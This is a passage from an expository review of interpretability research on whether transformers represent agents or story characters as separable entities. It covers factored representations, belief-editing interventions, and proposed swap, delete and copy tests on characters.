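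The method can also miscount agents. It counts two agents with the same goal as one, such as a person and a robot trying to satisfy that person's preferences. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the real goal, the method may label one of that goal's direct causes as the goal. For a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" rates them, the method finds two agents in a detailed graph and one in a coarser graph.

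### Separate directions for separate processes

To find where a model represents an agent, researchers need evidence about how the model arranges its variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on five hidden processes running side by side. Each process emits a symbol at every step, but the transformer receives a single token for each combination of five symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that there are five processes.

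The state of each of the five processes varies in two dimensions. An ideal predictor could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the directions for different processes were nearly orthogonal. The residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for all 242, but transformers with 480-dimensional residual streams gave similar results.

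The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. A strange token may now be either noise or real evidence about all five processes, so tracking the processes separately loses information. The transformers still used about 10 dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later used more dimensions, which recovered the missing information. Training thus seems to favour separate representations even where they make predictions slightly worse.

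These processes never influence each other, whereas people do. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the work to pairs of simple machines in which each one's output is the other's input. If the machines start out unrelated, an ideal observer's belief about the pair remains a product:

P(first in state *r*, second in state *s*) = P(first in *r*) × P(second in *s*)

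This works because the machines affect each other only through the symbols they exchange, and the observer sees all of them. In effect, the exchanged symbols are a Markov blanket between the machines.

Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both machines almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). However, probes on an untrained transformer already reached 0.83 in one version, so the intervention is more informative. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the transformer's belief about one machine with a belief from another sequence. The target was the prediction of an ideal observer who had changed their mind about that machine only. They measured success as

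gap closed = 1 − KL(edited, target) / KL(original, target)

where KL is a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The edits closed about 98% of the gap. This is the best evidence so far that a transformer can keep its representations of interacting agents separable.

The experiment has several limits. In two pairings that included another type of machine, three of the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap. A fourth left the predictions further from the target than no edit, which the researchers can't explain. They also made the edits after the last layer, just before the output, so the experiment does not show that an altered belief would carry through into later predictions. Each machine always supplied the same part of the token, so the directions might represent whichever machine supplies that part rather than a particular machine.

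The separation also depends on seeing everything the machines do. When the researchers hid one machine's symbols, the ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because its beliefs about the two machines no longer formed a product. The transformers' activations also spread over more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. Stories leave out much of what their characters do, so a reader's beliefs about one character will often depend on their beliefs about another.

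The closest evidence from ordinary language models concerns timing variables rather than agents. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four. In ten models, they found the plane that best represented the time since the last language switch, and the corresponding plane for topic changes. Deleting the language plane removed 84% of a retrained probe's above-chance accuracy for the time since the last language switch, while deleting the topic plane removed only 1.6%. For the time since the last topic change, deleting the topic plane removed 57% and deleting the language plane removed 2.8%.

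The two planes are not orthogonal, with an average angle of about 54° between their closest directions. Deletion can still be selective because a direction at 54° to a deleted plane keeps sin 54°, or about 81%, of its length. When Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted the language variable instead of deleting it, a probe's reading changed as intended, but the models' predictions showed no consistent effect specific to that variable.

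### Swapping, deleting and duplicating a character

Similar interventions could test whether a character is separable. Suppose each story in a set gives Noor, Ben and Mia their own belief, goal and mood. A researcher would use some of the stories to choose which activations represent each character, then make three kinds of edit to those activations in the other stories.

| Edit | Expected if characters are bounded entities | Evidence against |
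|---|---|---|
| Swap Noor's state with Ben's | belief, goal and mood all change places | some variables stay behind |
| Delete Noor's state | the model predicts as if the story had never described her | the model also loses facts about Ben or Mia |
| Copy Noor's state to a newcomer | the newcomer acts as Noor would, and the two can then diverge | changing Noor later also changes the newcomer |

Changes in predictions about the others are not always a fault. If Noor becomes angry, Ben should react. So the researcher should also write a version of the story in which the change really happens, and use the model's predictions for that version as the target. The side effects of an edit are then

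leakage = average KL(edited, target) for Ben and Mia / KL(original, target) for Noor

For a swap, the denominator would include both Ben's and Noor's changes, and Mia would be the bystander. Random edits of the same size would provide a baseline.

Feng and Steinhardt's experiment already swaps the labels at two names, but each person in it has only one attribute. If each person had a belief, a goal and a mood, the swap should move all three to the other person. If the belief and goal moved but the mood didn't, the model would be connecting moods with people in some other way.

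Deletion has to cover every position, since attention can otherwise bring the information back. Tang and colleagues' work suggests that separability may also fail at deletion. They found that a model handles "Remove the jar from Box 2" by attaching a tag to the jar that suppresses the word everywhere, not only in answers about Box 2. They used this finding to predict errors, which they then confirmed, and cancelling the tag fixed some of them. If a model treated people this way, it could become less likely to mention Ben's milk after Noor threw out hers.

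Duplicating Noor's state for a new character can show whether the edit copies her facts or only a label that points to them. If it copies only the label, the newcomer will seem to share Noor's beliefs, but changing "oat milk" to "almond milk" at the original word will change both characters' beliefs. Two characters with the same state also make a good test of whether the model can keep identical agents apart, which the clustering method could not do.

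### The arguments for and against bounded entities

The best argument for bounded entities is that tracking characters separately takes far fewer numbers. If ten characters can each be in nine states, tracking the probabilities for each character takes 80 numbers in total, while tracking them for every combination takes about 3.5 billion. This puts strong pressure on a large model to keep its characters separate, and small transformers do keep simple machines separate.

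Noor's actions connect her goal to her beliefs. Without that connection, the most compact representation would separate them too. Suppose one fridge contains milk and the other juice. Noor is equally likely to want either, and equally likely to believe that the milk is on the left or on the right. If she then goes left, either she wants milk and thinks it is on the left, or she wants juice and thinks the juice is on the left. Her goal and belief are both still uncertain, but each now determines the other. A model that tracked the two separately would lose this connection, though it could still track Ben separately without losing anything. The most compact accurate representation would therefore have a boundary around Noor's belief and goal together.

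This boundary would not hold if the text said only that "someone" took the last of the milk, because that would link Noor's state to Ben's. The boundary is also derived from what an ideal predictor needs, so actual models may not have it.

The best argument against bounded entities is that a language model must handle any number of characters, so it can't reserve a set of directions for each. It needs directions it can reuse, along with labels that link facts to people. The experiments on emotions found directions for the present speaker and the other speaker rather than for particular people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found the same with character traits. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters and trained a probe that could learn several different ways of reading the same trait. The probe learned one set of directions for the character being described and another,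 almost unrelated set for the previous character. When the text moves from Alice to Bob, Alice's trait moves from the first set to the second, so no part of the activations represents Alice throughout.

The model also used the two sets differently. It used the second set to work out who came after Alice, but not to answer who in the list is tall, even though a probe could read that answer there. Editing everything a probe can find about Alice might therefore change some predictions about her and not others, which we would not expect if her representation were a single unit.

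Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint sequence of two outputs can be described as the product of two interacting agents. So being able to divide a model's predictions between two agents isn't evidence that there are two. Their experiments tested whether the division is compact and whether a transformer uses it, neither of which the theorem guarantees.

Most of the evidence against bounded entities comes from linear methods. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that linear interventions may underestimate information that is nonlinear or spread over several sets of directions. Larger models may also work differently. Bogdan and Lindsey tested sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which seem to require a model to link two people to the same word. Most of the models they tried, including GPT-4o, struggled to answer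 questions about these sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them, and may have a better way of keeping each person's facts together.
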